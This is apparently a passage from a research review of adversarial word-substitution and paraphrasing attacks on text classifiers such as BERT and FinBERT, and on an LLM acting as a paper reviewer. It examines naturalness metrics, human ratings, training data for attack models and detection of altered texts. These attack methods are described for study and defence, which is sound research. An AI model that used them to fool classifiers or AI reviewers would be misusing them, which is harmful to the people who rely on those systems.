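A large language model can rewrite a phrase or a whole passage, so it is not limited to one token per gap. It may also have already learned the specialist vocabulary. Recent studies suggest that these models can usually keep to a specialist subject when given clear instructions, but few of the studies measured this directly.

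*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, to rewrite 200 medical questions in ten ways each. The instructions forbade any change to diagnoses, doses, negations or other clinical facts. Three smaller models then checked whether the original and the rewrite implied each other, and the researchers kept a rewrite if at least two agreed. Of 2,000 rewrites, 1,776 passed. A clinician rejected 15 of those for changing the meaning.

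A general model can therefore rephrase medical text accurately most of the time, but about one rewrite in nine failed the automatic check. The clinician reviewed only the rewrites that passed, so some of the failed ones may have been acceptable. The check is stricter than the similarity filter in BAE. Alkaeed and colleagues note that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can receive a high similarity score even though they contradict each other.

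The clinician checked the meaning of the rewrites but not whether they still sounded like medical questions. Some rewrites deliberately replaced clinical terms with everyday ones, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction", which keeps the meaning but changes the style, and style is part of a domain. The researchers also did not select rewrites for how well they fooled a model. An attack that did might favour faulty rewrites, just as BAE's search can favour words from the wrong domain.

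*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) comes closer to testing both conditions. A language model paraphrases a scientific paper's abstract to influence an AI reviewer's score. Human raters judged whether the paraphrase kept the original meaning and whether it read as natural, appropriate academic writing. They rated the adversarial paraphrases about as highly as ordinary ones on both counts, so optimizing for a better review score did not noticeably move the text out of its domain. However, abstracts are an easy case, and the result may not carry over to private text such as clinical notes.

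In finance, *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (Cioboata and Bildea, 2026) used a large model under much tighter constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced terms in financial news according to a fixed dictionary, such as "profit" with "loss" and "revenue" with "cost", while keeping the sentence grammatical. The victim was FinBERT, a BERT classifier trained on financial text. A headline about Neste Oil's rising operating profit became one about its rising operating cost, and FinBERT still classified it as positive.

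FinBERT kept its original label for 288 of 317 sentences (90.9%), which the paper counts as the attack's success rate. Attacks usually succeed by changing the label, but these edits were meant to invert the meaning, so keeping the label was the mistake. The figure cannot be compared with BAE's success rate, and it is weak evidence about Gemini's own word choice, since the words came from the dictionary.

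The study suggests that finance is an easier domain than medicine for a masked model. The number of tokens stayed the same in 96% of the edited sentences, and common financial terms such as "profit" and "losses" are single tokens. General BERT could therefore propose these terms, unlike many drug names.

Cioboata and Bildea also describe a 2024 study by Turetken and Leippold in which GPT-4o paraphrased financial text freely. Its paraphrases misled both FinBERT and FinGPT, a larger financial model, although GPT-4o had no special training for the attack.

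### Data requirements and remaining errors

The methods require very different resources, and several leave the choice of replacement words to a general source.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Typical remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology synonyms (Mondal) | A catalogue of names and a program to recognise them | Obsolete or rare names; general BERT still supplies other words |
| Domain embeddings (Dong and colleagues) | Unlabelled text from the domain | Related words that are not synonyms or do not fit the sentence |
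| Learned word ranking (Hossam and colleagues) | Labelled text from a similar domain | The same poor replacements as TextFooler |
| Scored dictionary (Enhos and colleagues) | Labelled text and many queries to a classifier | Effective but awkward words |
| Texts from a neighbouring domain (Datta) | Labelled text from that domain, but no queries | The whole text is on another subject |
| Rewriting by a large model (Alkaeed and colleagues) | Access to the model and a strict check on meaning | Changed facts or a change of style |

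Further pre-training, like training domain embeddings, needs only unlabelled text, but the resulting model also uses the rest of the sentence. None of these studies compared it with the alternatives on the same victim and with the same filters, so their success rates are not a sound basis for ranking the methods.

The best source of domain knowledge probably depends on the kind of word being replaced. A drug has a limited set of recognised names, and an ontology can list nearly all of them. The acceptable substitutes for "performances" depend on the film and the rest of the sentence, so no such list exists. An attacker who wants natural film reviews therefore needs a model trained on reviews, either through further pre-training or because a large general model's training data already included enough of them.

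## Who judges whether a substitution sounds natural

Zhang and colleagues mention human annotators but publish only automatic scores, so their finding that training on related reviews makes altered texts more natural depends on how well those scores measure naturalness. None of the usual scores measures whether a word belongs to the domain.

### What the automatic scores measure

*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) uses three scores that are common in this field: perplexity, grammar errors and sentence similarity.

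Perplexity usually comes from GPT-2, a model that predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text of m tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/m) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens) )

A language model's perplexity on a text would be 50 if it gave every token a probability of 1/50. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, computed perplexity for 2,786 passages from well-edited Wikipedia articles. Most passages of under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and longer ones scored lower. Repeating a passage's last ten tokens makes the text worse, but it cut the average perplexity from 412 to 36. In a slightly different sample, deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

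MR reviews are short enough to fall in the length range where perplexity varies most. This affects comparisons of perplexity between MR and IMDB, but it is much less of a problem when comparing a review with its own altered version, because a substitution barely changes the length.

Grammar-error counts usually come from LanguageTool, a free program with thousands of hand-written rules. "The finances are immaculate" is grammatical and "the script are immaculate" is not, so a grammar checker should flag only the second, even though the first contains the out-of-domain word. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, report that LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of altered texts, whereas people thought the attack had introduced errors in 40.6%.

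Sentence similarity compares the altered text with the original, so it doesn't directly measure naturalness. The vectors used to compute it can also be similar for very different words. Huang and colleagues give the example of "reject" and "accept", whose BERT vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.846.

### A general scorer has its own domain mismatch

A language model that scores naturalness averages over domains, just as an attack model does. Suppose one attack changes "directed" to "helmed" in the phrase "a taut thriller directed by a newcomer", and another changes it to "managed". Film journalists often write "helmed", but few would say that someone managed a thriller. In general text, though, "managed by" is more common than "helmed by".

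Suppose that a general model gives "helmed" a probability of 0.002 in this position and "managed" 0.008, while a model of film writing gives them 0.08 and 0.0002. To keep the sum simple, let each of the other six words have a probability of 0.1 under both models. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Replacement | Perplexity, general model | Perplexity, film model |
|---|---|---|
| helmed | 17.5 | 10.3 |
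| managed | 14.3 | 24.3 |

The general model rates "managed" as more likely than "helmed", while the film model rates "helmed" as much more likely. If the general model judged naturalness, an attack that had learned film vocabulary would score lower for using it.

Some scores correct for rare words. SLOR, which *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) applied to automatically shortened sentences, subtracts the log-probability that the words would have without any context:

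SLOR = ( ln p(sentence) − ln p(its words separately) ) / length

SLOR's correction for word frequency is meant to keep a sentence about Tuvalu from scoring worse than the same sentence about France just because "Tuvalu" is rarer. If "helmed" makes up one word in a million and "managed" one in 20,000, then "helmed" is 2,000 times as likely in this position as in text generally, and "managed" only 160 times. SLOR would therefore score "helmed" higher. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes SLOR as the most robust of the scoring functions that researchers compared with human judgments of sentences. But the correction applies to every rare word, including one from the wrong domain, and the probability in context still comes from a general model.

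*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) found that models specialised in law, medicine and accounting each had lower perplexity on their own field than comparable general models. *Paloma* (2023) measured perplexity across hundreds of domains and found that some models trained mostly on web crawls did unexpectedly badly on particular domains. The choice of scorer could therefore change which attack looks more natural. The problem is probably worst for clinical notes, which *CardioLM* (2026) describes as often "telegraphic, abbreviation-heavy". A general scorer may rate them as unnatural before anyone has altered them.

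Scoring with a model trained on film reviews would help, but only if the attack model wasn't trained on the same reviews. Otherwise the scorer would favour the attack model's words. If the attack model was trained on IMDB, a fair scorer would have to be trained on film reviews from another source.

### The score in the 2023 comparison

Zhang and colleagues describe their naturalness score as the reciprocal of perplexity under RoBERTa. The formula that Huang and colleagues published for it is different. If p is a word's probability given the words around it, then

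naturalness = 0.6 × (lowest p) + 0.4 × (average p)

The true reciprocal of perplexity is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which one very improbable word can lower sharply. The published formula gives the lowest probability more weight than the average. But in most reviews the lowest probability is close to zero with or without an attack, because the review already contains a word that is nearly impossible to guess, such as the surname "roussillon". The score therefore depends almost entirely on the average.

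A single bad substitution therefore changes the score very little. In the earlier invented figures, a general model gave "performances" a probability of 0.045 and "finances" 0.0009. Replacing "performances" with "finances" in a nine-word review lowers the average probability by about 0.005 and the score by 0.002, ignoring any effect on neighbouring words.

The gap between training on related and unrelated text was 0.040. If it came only from the average, the average probability of all the words would have to differ by 0.1. Two or three substitutions in a 20-word review could hardly cause that difference by themselves. Some of the gap may come from the neighbouring words, and some from the two versions of the attack succeeding on different reviews. The gap is still evidence that the training text matters, but it does not show that training on related text removed words like "finances".

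Huang and colleagues recruited 150 crowd workers with degrees and English as a first language to check their score against human judgment. Three workers rated each of 500 altered texts for fluency and naturalness. On MR, the score had a 0.59 probability of ranking a randomly chosen natural text above an unnatural one (its AUC), while chance would give 0.5. On average, BERT did better than RoBERTa as the scoring model, yet Zhang and colleagues chose RoBERTa.

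The ranking of attacks also depends on the victim. Among the four older attacks on MR, PWWS had the highest naturalness score against a BERT victim (0.171) and BAE the lowest (0.163). Against DistilBERT, BAE had the highest (0.143) and PWWS the lowest (0.119). Zhang and colleagues' own attack never scored more than 0.006 above the best of the four, and in one setting it tied with BAE.

### What human raters found

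Li and colleagues asked three annotators to label texts and rate their grammar, using 100 original texts and 100 altered by BERT-Attack for each of two tasks. On IMDB, the average grammar rating fell from 3.9 out of 5 for the original reviews to 3.7 for the altered ones, and the annotators' labelling accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.85. With samples of this size, the drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance. On MNLI, the grammar rating fell from 4.0 to 3.6 and accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.70, a drop in accuracy too large to attribute to chance.

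The change on IMDB is small partly because the reviews are long, so most of what the annotators read was the original text. Another reason is that the question was about grammar, and an out-of-domain noun in a grammatical sentence should not lower the rating.

BAE's human evaluation came closer to measuring domain fit. Garg and Ramakrishnan showed three annotators 50 original texts to give them a sense of the data. The annotators then rated other texts from 1 ("sure adversarial sample") to 5 ("sure original sample"), considering the grammar and how likely the text was to come from the original dataset. On one dataset, original texts averaged 4.26, texts with BAE's replacements 3.91 and texts with TextFooler's 3.17. On another, the averages were 4.35, 3.89 and 3.41.

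An annotator who has just read 50 film reviews might well notice "finances". But the rating combines grammar and origin in one number, so "the finances are immaculate" and "the script are immaculate" could both receive a 3, the first for an out-of-place word and the second for bad grammar. Ratings dropped more in BAE's study than in BERT-Attack's, but BAE's texts averaged only 10 to 20 words, which made each change more conspicuous, so the larger drop does not show that BAE is less natural.

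Li and colleagues compared CLARE directly with TextFooler. They took 300 news items that both had successfully attacked and asked people which version was better. On similarity to the original, 56% of responses favoured CLARE and 16% favoured TextFooler. This is a clear preference, but people can prefer one version even when both sound unnatural.

In the largest study, Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words, including the output of nine attacks. Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

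| Attack | Judged computer-altered | Altered words found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 50.6% | 35.1% |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 45.4% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 45.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 50.3% |

The second column covers only texts that the participant already suspected, and participants did not know how many words to look for. The masked-model attacks did not consistently arouse less suspicion than the older ones, since BERT-Attack did slightly worse than TextFooler. Using a language model to suggest words is evidently not enough to make the text look human-written.

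Clarity was closely related to suspicion. Participants thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the least clear texts but only 25.5% of the clearest. An out-of-domain word might raise suspicion by making a sentence harder to understand, but so might a wrong synonym, and the survey included no question to distinguish the two.

Dyrmishi and colleagues' conclusion about grammar is doubtful. They state that participants reported more errors in texts they took for originals (73.0% against 44.6%). But the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, and 73.0% is the figure for the answer "no". This most naturally means that participants suspected alteration in 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes.

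### Stricter filters and the price in success

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers re-rate the output of two published attacks, TextFooler and an evolutionary attack called GeneticAttack. They chose 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten answers on each. Workers rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 that the researchers had set. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

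The wording of the question affects people's ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that when people rate how "similar" two sentences are, they tend to give high ratings to pairs that share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

They then tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between sentences at 0.98 with a different encoder, and used LanguageTool to reject any change that added an error.

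| Dataset | Meaning (1–5) | Texts with added grammar errors | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 52.8% → 0% | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 61.2% → 0% | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 28.3% → 0% | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The zeros for grammar errors are automatic, because LanguageTool was used both to filter the examples and to check the results. Human judgments give independent evidence of improvement. On MR, workers correctly told original from altered reviews 69.2% of the time before the change and 58.8% after it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

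Most of the lost success came from the filters on meaning. Morris and colleagues found that removing only the grammar check raised success on MR from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing only the word-similarity threshold raised it to 52.9%. Neither attack takes its candidates from a masked model, so these figures do not show how equally strict filters would affect BAE. No one has measured how much a filter for domain would reduce an attack's success.

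Morris and colleagues have a category that would cover domain errors. They call a text non-suspicious if a reader would not think someone had modified it, and note that this depends on the setting. Their example of a failure is "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?", which is grammatical and keeps Shakespeare's meaning but not his vocabulary. However, they asked survey participants only whether a text was real or computer-altered, so the results cannot distinguish this kind of error from a clumsy synonym.

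### Asking whether a word belongs

Recent studies still mostly ask raters about naturalness in general. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), four evaluators rated how human-written each sentence seemed. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) altered scientific abstracts, where technical vocabulary matters, but asked three students to rate only coherence, fluency and grammar. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) asked ten annotators how likely a human was to have written each text. The annotators found the rewrites somewhat less natural than the originals, although the automatic scores had shown no loss.

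*Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) had professionals with at least three years of programming experience judge whether substituted names in computer code looked natural. Mondal had biomedical experts rate medical texts, and the 2026 study of paraphrased abstracts asked whether the abstracts read as appropriate academic writing. None of these studies compared a general attack model with one trained on related text.

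A test of domain fit could use raters who regularly read or write film reviews. They would see a review with one word marked and answer separately whether the sentence was grammatical, whether its meaning was clear, and whether a film reviewer might use that word there. The marked word would be the original, a substitute from general BERT, or a substitute from BERT trained on related reviews, and the raters would not know which. Including a few words deliberately chosen not to fit a film review would show whether the raters were paying attention to domain.

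Varying the context is a second way to separate domain from grammar. In *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020), people rated sentences alone, in their real context and in a random one. Raters could likewise see the same sentence presented as part of a film review or a company report. A grammatical error should lower the rating in both settings, while "finances" should lower it more in the film review.

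A study would need about 200 substitutions from each attack model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of words that raters accept. That is twice BERT-Attack's sample for each task. Each word would also need several raters, because only about half the workers in Morris and colleagues' survey on meaning chose the most popular of the five answers.

The raters should judge a sample of each model's candidate words as well as the words the attack finally used. If out-of-domain words were much more common among the final choices than among the candidates, that would be direct evidence that the search favours them.

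## Attack models trained on the victim's own dataset

An attacker who wants replacement words that fit the victim's domain could train the attack model on the victim's own training data, since no other corpus would match that domain more closely. Zhang and colleagues advise against this because, they claim, the altered texts would then lie close to the victim's training data, which would lower the success rate. They therefore used IMDB to attack a victim trained on MR.

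They report no experiment designed to test this claim. If their ablation did train one attack model on MR instead of IMDB, it tested the claim by accident, and attack success did not fall. If "MR" is a mistake, the paper has no result on the question.

The claim could still be true for several reasons. The victim may be more accurate on text similar to its training data, the attack model may learn to propose words that keep the original label, or that model may overfit a small set of texts and have too few alternative words to propose.

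### Accuracy near the training data

Classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on texts like those they were trained on, as Datta's did on reviews of their own kind of product. They may also make fewer mistakes on individual words that appeared in their labelled training examples. An attack model trained on the victim's dataset will tend to propose those words. A model trained on IMDB has more words to choose from. IMDB's 25,000 training reviews contain roughly 5 million words, while MR's 9,000 contain about 180,000, so IMDB must include many words that were not in the labelled reviews used to train an MR victim.

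But an attack leaves most of the text unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' attack changes about two words in a 20-word MR review. The original review came from the same source as the training data, so even a perfectly chosen replacement can hardly bring it much closer to that data. Closeness to the training data also doesn't guarantee a correct label, since their BERT victim misclassified 16% of unaltered MR test reviews.

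An attack also gets many tries. Suppose each altered version of a review has an independent 5% chance of fooling the victim. At least one of 20 versions will then succeed 64% of the time. If training on the victim's own data halves the chance per version to 2.5%, the attack's success rate falls to 40%. With 100 versions, it falls only from 99% to 92%. Versions of one review are not really independent, but the effect of the training data should be easiest to see in an attack with few queries.

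*DA3* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) comes nearest to testing how closeness to the victim's data affects an attack. It describes a white-box attack whose attack model starts from a copy of BERT already fine-tuned on the victim's dataset. Part of its further training penalises altered texts for their distance from the average of the victim's training data, calculated from the model's internal vectors. Removing that penalty raised the success rate on SST-2 from 77.2% to 83.1%, as one would expect if closeness hurts an attack. The rate rose only from 96.6% to 97.2% on CoLA, where the classifier judges grammar, stayed at 98.5% on RTE, an inference task, and fell from 99.2% to 98.0% on MRPC, where the classifier decides whether two sentences are paraphrases.

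I would not put much weight on the SST-2 result.

Success on that dataset varied widely with other changes to the training, reaching 98.3% when the researchers removed a different part of the loss. On the other three tasks, success was too near 100% to rise much. Wang and colleagues also point out that the text closest to the original is the original itself, which cannot fool the victim. An attack must therefore fail if its text is close enough to the original, but this doesn't show how near an ordinary attack model comes to that point.

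### Positive words in positive reviews

Putting a positive word into a positive review usually doesn't change its label. *Contextual Augmentation* (Kobayashi, 2018) replaces words to produce extra training examples for classifiers, where a replacement that contradicts the label does harm. In the positive sentence "the actors are fantastic", a language model asked to replace "fantastic" often gives high probability to "bad" and "terrible" as well as "good" and "entertaining". When Kobayashi also gave the model the label "positive", its top suggestions included "funny", "honest" and "good", while with the label "negative" they included "tired", "forgettable" and "dull". *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (2018) applies the same idea to BERT, fine-tuning it on a labelled dataset with the label as an extra input.

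Zhang and colleagues' attack model receives no label, but it can still learn from reviews which words tend to occur together, and the rest of a review often reveals what the reviewer thought. Suppose the attack masks "superb" in the review "a superb film from a director at her peak" and considers 20 candidates. The review and the numbers below are invented.

| Kind of candidate | Chance of fooling the victim | Candidates from a general model | Candidates from a model trained on reviews |
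|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, such as "lovely" | 2% | 8 | 14 |
| Neutral, such as "short" | 5% | 8 | 5 |
| Negative, such as "dull" | 60% | 4 | 1 |

On average, 2.96 of the general model's candidates flip the label, compared with 1.13 from the model trained on reviews. Most of the extra flips come from negative words like "dull". A reader would probably also label "a dull film from a director at her peak" negative, so these flips aren't adversarial examples. If we count only positive and neutral words, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.56 for the general model and 0.53 for the model trained on reviews.

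This mechanism would also apply to related text. A model learns much the same associations from IMDB reviews as from MR reviews, so the mechanism gives no reason to prefer IMDB. Its effect may also be weak. In Kobayashi's tests, giving the model the label raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about 0.2 points over replacements chosen without it. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) adds that even a BERT model that receives the label may stop preserving that label when training data are scarce.

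### Many passes over a small dataset

Task-adaptive pre-training makes many passes over the task's training set, which is often small. This pre-training helps classifiers a little, but an attack needs a varied list of candidate words. A model that has overfit to a few thousand reviews may put nearly all its probability on one word, often the original.

The damage depends on how the attack chooses its candidates. If it samples words in proportion to their probabilities and the original word has a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten draws return the original word and are wasted. Zhang and colleagues' attack uses the 20 most probable words, however low their probabilities, so the original takes only one place. The other 19 could still be too alike to be useful. An attack with a probability threshold, such as CLARE, would also lose candidates that fall below it.

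Researchers normally attack test reviews, which the attack model has not memorised even if it has memorised the training set. Memorisation is a greater risk when an attacker trains the model on the same texts that the attack will alter. Repetition is a problem with small datasets in general, so a hundred passes through 9,000 IMDB sentences might narrow the candidates as much as a hundred passes through the victim's own dataset.

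### Training on every label but the original

In *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020) fine-tuned a separate BERT for each class on the target dataset, leaving out that class's texts. For example, the attack rewrites a sports story using a model fine-tuned only on world, business and technology news. This is meant to shift the model's samples towards labels other than the original. On MR, which has only two labels, the model that rewrites positive reviews is fine-tuned only on negative ones. The published settings imply about 35 passes through those negative reviews.

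The attack repeatedly masks a word or a short block of words and samples a replacement, favoring words that have a high probability under BERT and keep the sentence's summed word embeddings close to the original's. Xu and colleagues compared it with TextFooler under a strict and a loose set of limits on similarity and perplexity, counting only results that stayed within the limits. Their attack left the victim less accurate than TextFooler did in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was MR under the strict limits, where accuracy was 60.7% after their attack and 60.1% after TextFooler. Under the loose limits, the figures were 26.9% and 38.7%.

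Training on the victim's dataset did not prevent these attacks from working. The results don't show whether leaving out a class helped, because the paper includes no attack model trained on all the classes. A comparison with TextFooler is a poor substitute, since TextFooler also differs in its candidates, its search and the number of words it changes.

Leaving out the original label may also make the attack more likely to change a text's true label. In one business story, "toothpaste maker" Colgate-Palmolive became a "software maker", and the victim reclassified the story as technology, which is reasonable for the new text. In a negative film review, a complaint about what "won't fly with most intelligent viewers" turned into a remark about "this rather intelligent movie". Xu and colleagues report no human ratings, so the share of genuine adversarial examples is unknown.

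Two of the same researchers later revised the attack. Xu and Veeramachaneni (2021), in *Attacking Text Classifiers via Sentence Rewriting Sampler*, describe fine-tuning BERT on the victim's training set without leaving out any class. They also asked people to label the altered texts. Two versions of the attack, which differ in how they measure sentence similarity, gave these results on MR:

| Attack | Victim's accuracy after attack | Altered texts that people gave the original label |
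|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 9.5% | 73.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 13.9% | 69.0% |
| BAE | 37.5% | 58.0% |
| Rewriting, Universal Sentence Encoder | 2.2% | 57.5% |
| Rewriting, RoBERTa similarity model | 0.6% | 71.3% |

The victim's accuracy before the attack was 88.1%, so the version with the RoBERTa similarity model succeeded on about 99% of the reviews it could attack. Multiplying that by the share of texts that kept their label gives about 71% genuine successes, compared with about 66% for TextFooler. The human evaluation covered 100 texts per attack, so the difference could be due to chance. But after allowing for changed labels, an attack model trained on all of the victim's text did at least about as well as the best earlier method.

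This is evidence against a large, unavoidable penalty but does not rule out a moderate one. The attack makes 50 rewrites of each text, with 200 replacement steps in each, so it has up to 10,000 chances to change a single review. A search that long could hide a considerable loss in the quality of individual candidates. The attack also replaces three words at a time, partly to avoid getting the original text back. Xu and Veeramachaneni observe that masking either word of "I am" tends to return the same phrase. Their ablation removes parts of the search but does not compare the fine-tuned BERT with an ordinary one.

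### A filter that knows the labels

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, used the victim's dataset for the opposite purpose, to keep the original label. Their attack, PLAT, replaces whole phrases. A general language model, BART, proposes up to 5,000 replacements for a phrase. A version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the target dataset with each text's label placed in front of it, then calculates

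R = L(phrase | original label) / max L(phrase | any other label)

where L is the likelihood of the phrase in that context. PLAT rejects a phrase if R is below 1, meaning that it would be more at home in a text with another label. Of the phrases that remain, it picks the one that most lowers the victim's confidence.

With this filter, PLAT still succeeded on 98.4% of Yelp reviews, compared with 97.3% for CLARE and 94.5% for TextFooler, so words that suit the original label can fool a classifier. In one review, PLAT changed "I love this place" to "I can't recommend Aptopia enough", which is still praise, but the victim labelled the review negative. CLARE changed the same sentence to "I hate this place".

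Human raters examined 100 successful attacks from each method on Yelp. They judged that PLAT preserved the label in 77.1% of cases, compared with 49.8% for CLARE and 53.5% for MAYA, an attack that paraphrases parts of sentences. Fewer texts kept their full meaning (39.8% for PLAT and 33.3% for CLARE), so the filter preserves the label much better than the meaning.

The human ratings compare whole attacks, and PLAT differs from CLARE in more than its filter. Lei and colleagues tested the filter separately, but only indirectly, by training new classifiers on PLAT's altered reviews paired with the original labels. They reasoned that wrong labels would make a classifier worse. Accuracy on real Yelp reviews was 88.8% with the filter and 87.3% without it. This 1.5-point difference supports the filter but suggests a smaller benefit than the human ratings might.

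PLAT has limited bearing on Zhang and colleagues' claim because its phrases still come from a general model. It shows that an attack can use the victim's data to reject candidates and still succeed, but not that it can safely use the data to generate them. Lei and colleagues came closer to testing this in one variant, where they replaced BART with a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on the Yelp training corpus to fill gaps. The victim was also trained on Yelp, and the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time, so there is no sign that sharing the data hurt it. But with 5,000 candidates per phrase and success already near 100%, any harm would have been hard to detect.

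An attack model's behavior probably depends more on which texts and labels it was trained on than on whether the victim has seen them. A model trained only on negative reviews and one trained only on positive reviews are both close to an MR victim's training set, yet they should suggest opposite words for the same gap. When the attacked review is positive, the negative model probably raises the success rate but changes the true label, while the positive model protects the label but may lower the success rate. A model trained on all the reviews without labels has to infer the sentiment from context.

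### Whether an attacker would have the data

A black-box attacker usually has no access to the victim's training data, so the warning is unnecessary in many real cases. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), a study of attacks on commercial language services, notes that the services' owners tend to use in-house datasets, so an attacker can hardly know what the training data look like. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) assumes that real attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution.

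Research experiments are different because victims are usually trained on public datasets such as MR. A company that fine-tunes a classifier on a public dataset would be exposed in the same way, and developers testing their own classifier have all its data. PLAT and the class-by-class method of Xu and colleagues also need labels. An attacker with unlabelled text could get approximate labels by querying the victim, but this would take many more queries.

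Having the victim's dataset clearly helps with a different kind of attack, in which the attacker prepares examples on a stand-in model and then tries them on the victim. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) classifies these attacks. Its best case for the attacker includes having the victim's dataset, and its worst case includes having a different one. A stand-in needs to make the same mistakes as the victim, whereas an attack model only needs to suggest useful words, so the same dataset could help an attacker build a good stand-in and still be a bad choice for training the attack model.

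As a middle option, an attacker can often collect new text from the same source as the victim's training set. For example, someone attacking a classifier of short film reviews could gather other short reviews from the same website without having the training set itself. Existing experiments don't show whether this works better than using the training set.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would use one attack and one victim and vary only the text that the attack model learns from. MR has 10,662 sentences. Researchers could train the victim on 4,000 of them and then train three copies of BERT to predict hidden words, each on an equal amount of text:

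- the victim's own 4,000 sentences, without their labels
- another 4,000 sentences from MR that the victim has never seen
- sentences of similar length from IMDB, matched for total number of words

The sets should contain equal amounts of text, because the full IMDB training set has about 30 times as many words as MR's, which would confuse the effect of relatedness with that of size. Each set should also have equal numbers of positive and negative texts. The number of passes, candidate list length, filters and query limit should be the same throughout. An untrained BERT would provide a baseline.

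The remaining 2,662 sentences would be enough for the attacks. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 56% to 51%, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 sentences per attack model if each model attacks different sentences, and probably fewer if all the models attack the same ones. They should repeat the training several times, since a single run may be unusually good or bad. They could also swap the two sets of MR sentences and train a second victim, to check whether one set was harder to learn from.

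If the model trained on the victim's own sentences did worse than the one trained on unseen MR sentences, Zhang and colleagues would be right that using the victim's training data is especially harmful. If both did worse than the IMDB model by the same amount, something about MR's text would be the cause, and avoiding the exact training set would not help. Training each model for both 3 and 100 passes would show whether repetition narrows the range of candidates, whichever text the model was trained on.

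People would also need to label the successful texts. If the training lowered raw success but not success among texts whose labels were unchanged, that would mean it had mainly stopped the attack from turning positive reviews into negative ones.

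## How far adversarial examples lie from the training data

The argument that an attack's search favours out-of-domain words and the warning against training on the victim's dataset both assume that a classifier makes more mistakes on text unlike its training data. Researchers have measured how unusual successful adversarial examples are, mostly to detect them. The examples are unusual by several measures, but much of the evidence has an explanation unrelated to domain.

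### Confidence and distance

Maximum softmax probability is the victim's confidence in the label it chooses. Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and the measure is the largest of them:

MSP(x) = max_y p(y | x)

If the victim assigns a review probabilities of 0.97 for positive and 0.03 for negative, the MSP is 0.97. With two labels, the MSP cannot fall below 0.5.

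Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text lies from the training data as a whole. Before choosing a label, the victim turns each text into a vector z. Let μ be the average vector of the training texts and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the vector varies and how the numbers vary together. Then

MD(x) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. A text at (1, 1) and a text at (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16. The second text is farther away because texts that are high on one number are rarely low on the other, even though each of its numbers is normal on its own. "Finances" in a film review might have a similar effect, since the word is common but unusual in that context.

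However, the vectors come from a network trained to separate labels, so distances between them may reflect little about subject or style. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) compared vectors from BERT classifiers. Changing some of the words in a Yelp review to make it adversarial moved its vector by 3.5 on average, almost as far as the average distance of 3.7 between different reviews.

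### Measurements on BERT-Attack's examples

In their DA3 study, Wang and colleagues plotted a BERT classifier's confidence, and distance from its training data, for texts that BERT-Attack had altered to fool it. On SST-2 and on MRPC, the paraphrase task, the classifier's confidence was above 0.9 for most original texts and generally lower for altered ones, with most altered MRPC texts below 0.6. Altered texts were also further from the training data, clearly on SST-2 but only slightly on MRPC.

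The drop in confidence also appeared with DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words instead of substituting them. Misspelling a word does not bring in language from another domain, so a drop in confidence is not specific to domain mismatch.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such examples are easy to detect. They set a threshold for each measure from the training data, apparently so that only about 1% of training texts would exceed it. Their success rates with and without detection imply that the thresholds caught these shares of BERT-Attack's successful examples:

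| Dataset | BERT victim: confidence | BERT victim: distance | RoBERTa victim: confidence | RoBERTa victim: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
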